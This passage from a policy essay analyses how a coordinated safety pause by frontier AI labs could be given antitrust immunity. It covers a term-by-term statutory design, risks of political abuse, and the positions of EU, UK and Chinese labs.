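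An administration that wanted to supervise the labs might be worse than one that didn't. Approving a pause means deciding when the country's most valuable AI companies may compete, and an official could use that power to extract unrelated concessions. In an election year, the office might tell a lab seeking approval that it would move faster if the lab's chatbot were more favorable to the President, or if the lab dropped its objections to some military use of its models. The office might also confirm failures faster at companies the White House disliked than at those it liked.

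Antitrust enforcement has faced this kind of pressure before. In April 1971 President Nixon called the deputy attorney general and ordered him to drop an antitrust appeal against the conglomerate ITT. The Justice Department settled its cases against the company that summer. The public got no confirmation of Nixon's order until October 1973.

Amodei recognised this problem in June and proposed limiting the government's power to the four listed risks and requiring protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. An antitrust supervisor would need similar limits, and a rule that every contact with the White House about a pending decision goes on the record. Such rules make abuse easier to prove, though the proof may come after a 90-day pause has ended.

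### A design, term by term

The following design combines what courts require of state supervisors with parts of section 708, California's ride-hail law and METR's terms at Anthropic. No bill before Congress contains this design, and the numbers in it are judgement calls.

The statute should cover only agreements to suspend the members' own training or release after a model fails a named test for a listed danger. It should not cover agreements about prices, customers or chip sales. This leaves little room for a cartel, but it also excludes the industry-wide speed limits that the labs discussed in November. Congress could add those later if there is a measure that the labs can't easily game.

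Labs would apply in advance, and a federal office would publish the application and decide within 45 days. If the office missed the deadline, the agreement would not take effect, because after *Ticor* silence should mean refusal. A hostile office could then block a pause by ignoring the application, so the labs should be able to ask a court to order the office to decide, but not to approve the agreement.

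For a pause under an approved agreement, the office would only have to confirm the failed test within 48 hours. New dangers need a separate emergency track, because nobody can write a test in advance for an unforeseen danger. Labs on this track could pause together for up to 14 days as soon as they notified the office, but would need its approval to extend the pause. Subscribers might then bear two weeks of a restraint that no official had reviewed, which would cost them about $9 million at the earlier illustration's rate of $60 million for a 90-day pause.

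The office would have continuing access to test logs, compute records and any internal model the agreement covers, whether or not a pause was in force. Its staff would work on the labs' machines where possible, and could not take a job at a lab for two years after leaving. The two-year ban would protect the labs but make it harder for the office to hire good people.

Congress would also have to decide how else officials may use what they learn. Labs would show the office as little as possible if it could pass everything to the FTC, but a complete ban on sharing would force an official who found evidence of an imminent attack to keep quiet. A reasonable compromise is to allow disclosure to other agencies when lives or critical infrastructure are in danger.

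The head of the office could veto an agreement, shorten it or end a pause at any time, giving written reasons that refer only to the listed danger and to competition. If the President could dismiss this person, voters would know whom to blame for a bad pause, but the President could also threaten the official. A fixed term would give the official more independence but less accountability, and the courts may not allow it.

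Each pause would end after 90 days unless the office found new evidence for extending it, and no lab could spend more than 180 days in joint pauses in any two-year period. The cap would keep repeated renewals from turning a safety measure into a permanent agreement not to compete. But the labs might also reach the cap during a real emergency, and they would then have to go to Congress or pause independently.

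The office would publish every agreement and decision, removing only dangerous technical details and trade secrets. It should also have to say when it has withheld evidence important to its conclusion, as METR is allowed to do. Publication would let customers and smaller rivals challenge a pause, but it would reveal which lab's model failed. That lab might lose customers for testing honestly, which is a reason to publish the length of the pause at once and the details of the failure later.

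Any developer could join on the same terms, with fees proportional to revenue. The Frontier Model Forum currently has no startup members, and SpaceXAI doesn't belong to it either, according to Just Security. More members would make a pause fairer and more effective, but also harder to negotiate and to keep secret until it starts. Developers that stayed out would remain free to train and could challenge an approval in court.

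A lab would lose its immunity if it lied to the office, trained in secret or used the meetings to discuss prices. It would then face treble damages for the whole period, while members that had not known about the violation would stay protected. These conditions concern a lab's conduct, whereas the test in the Schiff-Banks bill depends mainly on its motive, which a jury may take years to decide. The drawback of the clearer rule is that a lab would keep its immunity even if it supported a pause only because its next model was late.

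### Europe and Britain have their own law

An American official can't protect the labs from European competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition within the EU, and it applies to foreign companies that carry out such an agreement there. The four labs sell to Europeans, so Article 101 would probably apply to a joint delay of new models.

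In the *Wood Pulp* case (1988), some of the pulp producers belonged to an export association that the US Webb-Pomerene Act exempted from American antitrust law. They argued before the EU's Court of Justice that Europe should not punish what the United States had permitted. The court answered that the act allowed export cartels but did not require them, so the companies could obey both laws by not forming one.

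The four labs would have the same difficulty, because they would ask for approval voluntarily. They would have a better argument if an American official ordered the pause, since they could not obey both governments. So the more freedom the design above leaves the labs to decide whether to pause, the weaker their position in Europe would be.

The fines could also be larger than the American damages. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, or $5 billion for one with revenue of $50 billion. In the earlier illustration, the trebled damages for a 90-day pause totaled $180 million for all four labs. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The case resembles the American smog suit, except that the Commission found a violation.

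European law does allow for joint research. Felstead quotes the EU's 2023 regulation on research and development agreements, which states that consumers can generally be expected to benefit when companies combine complementary skills or assets. The regulation automatically exempts many such agreements, but competitors normally qualify only if their combined market share is 25% or less, and it does not cover agreements to limit output. The exemption might therefore help two small labs build a safety test together, but it would not cover a pause among the four leading labs.

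The labs could still argue for an individual exemption under Article 101. They would have to show that the pause improved products or technical progress, that consumers got a fair share of the benefit, that no less restrictive measure would achieve the same result, and that substantial competition remained. The Commission's guidelines on sustainability agreements count benefits to wider society if the people who benefit largely overlap with the customers who pay. A pause that prevents attacks on European hospitals and power grids would also protect the labs' subscribers, so this argument might succeed. The Commission could also write an informal comfort letter, as it did in April 2020 for drug makers cooperating to address shortages of hospital medicines, though the letter would not bind national courts.

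Britain has its own prohibition in the Competition Act 1998, and Google DeepMind, one of the four labs, has its headquarters in London and would carry out part of the pause there. But unlike the European Commission, British ministers can exclude an agreement from the prohibition by order if there are "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". They did this in 2020 so that supermarkets could coordinate on supplies during the pandemic. A British order that took effect whenever the American office confirmed a pause would protect the labs in both countries, if ministers were willing to let an American official decide when it applied.

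### Labs in China

Antitrust immunity cannot give a Chinese lab a reason to stop. Amodei's third step, an understanding with authoritarian governments, would need diplomacy and a way to check compliance. The American office would have neither the right nor the means to inspect data centres in China.

The effect of a pause on Chinese labs would also depend on what the American labs held back. Just Security reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the Chinese company Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable in developing its Kimi K3 model. Delaying the release of a finished model would make foreign labs wait longer to copy it, but if the four labs stopped training and kept selling their existing models, foreign labs could keep copying those and catch up. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in mid-2026 that models with freely downloadable weights, many of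 them Chinese, were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. An official asked to extend a 90-day halt in training to 180 days would have to decide whether the repair was worth losing most of that lead.
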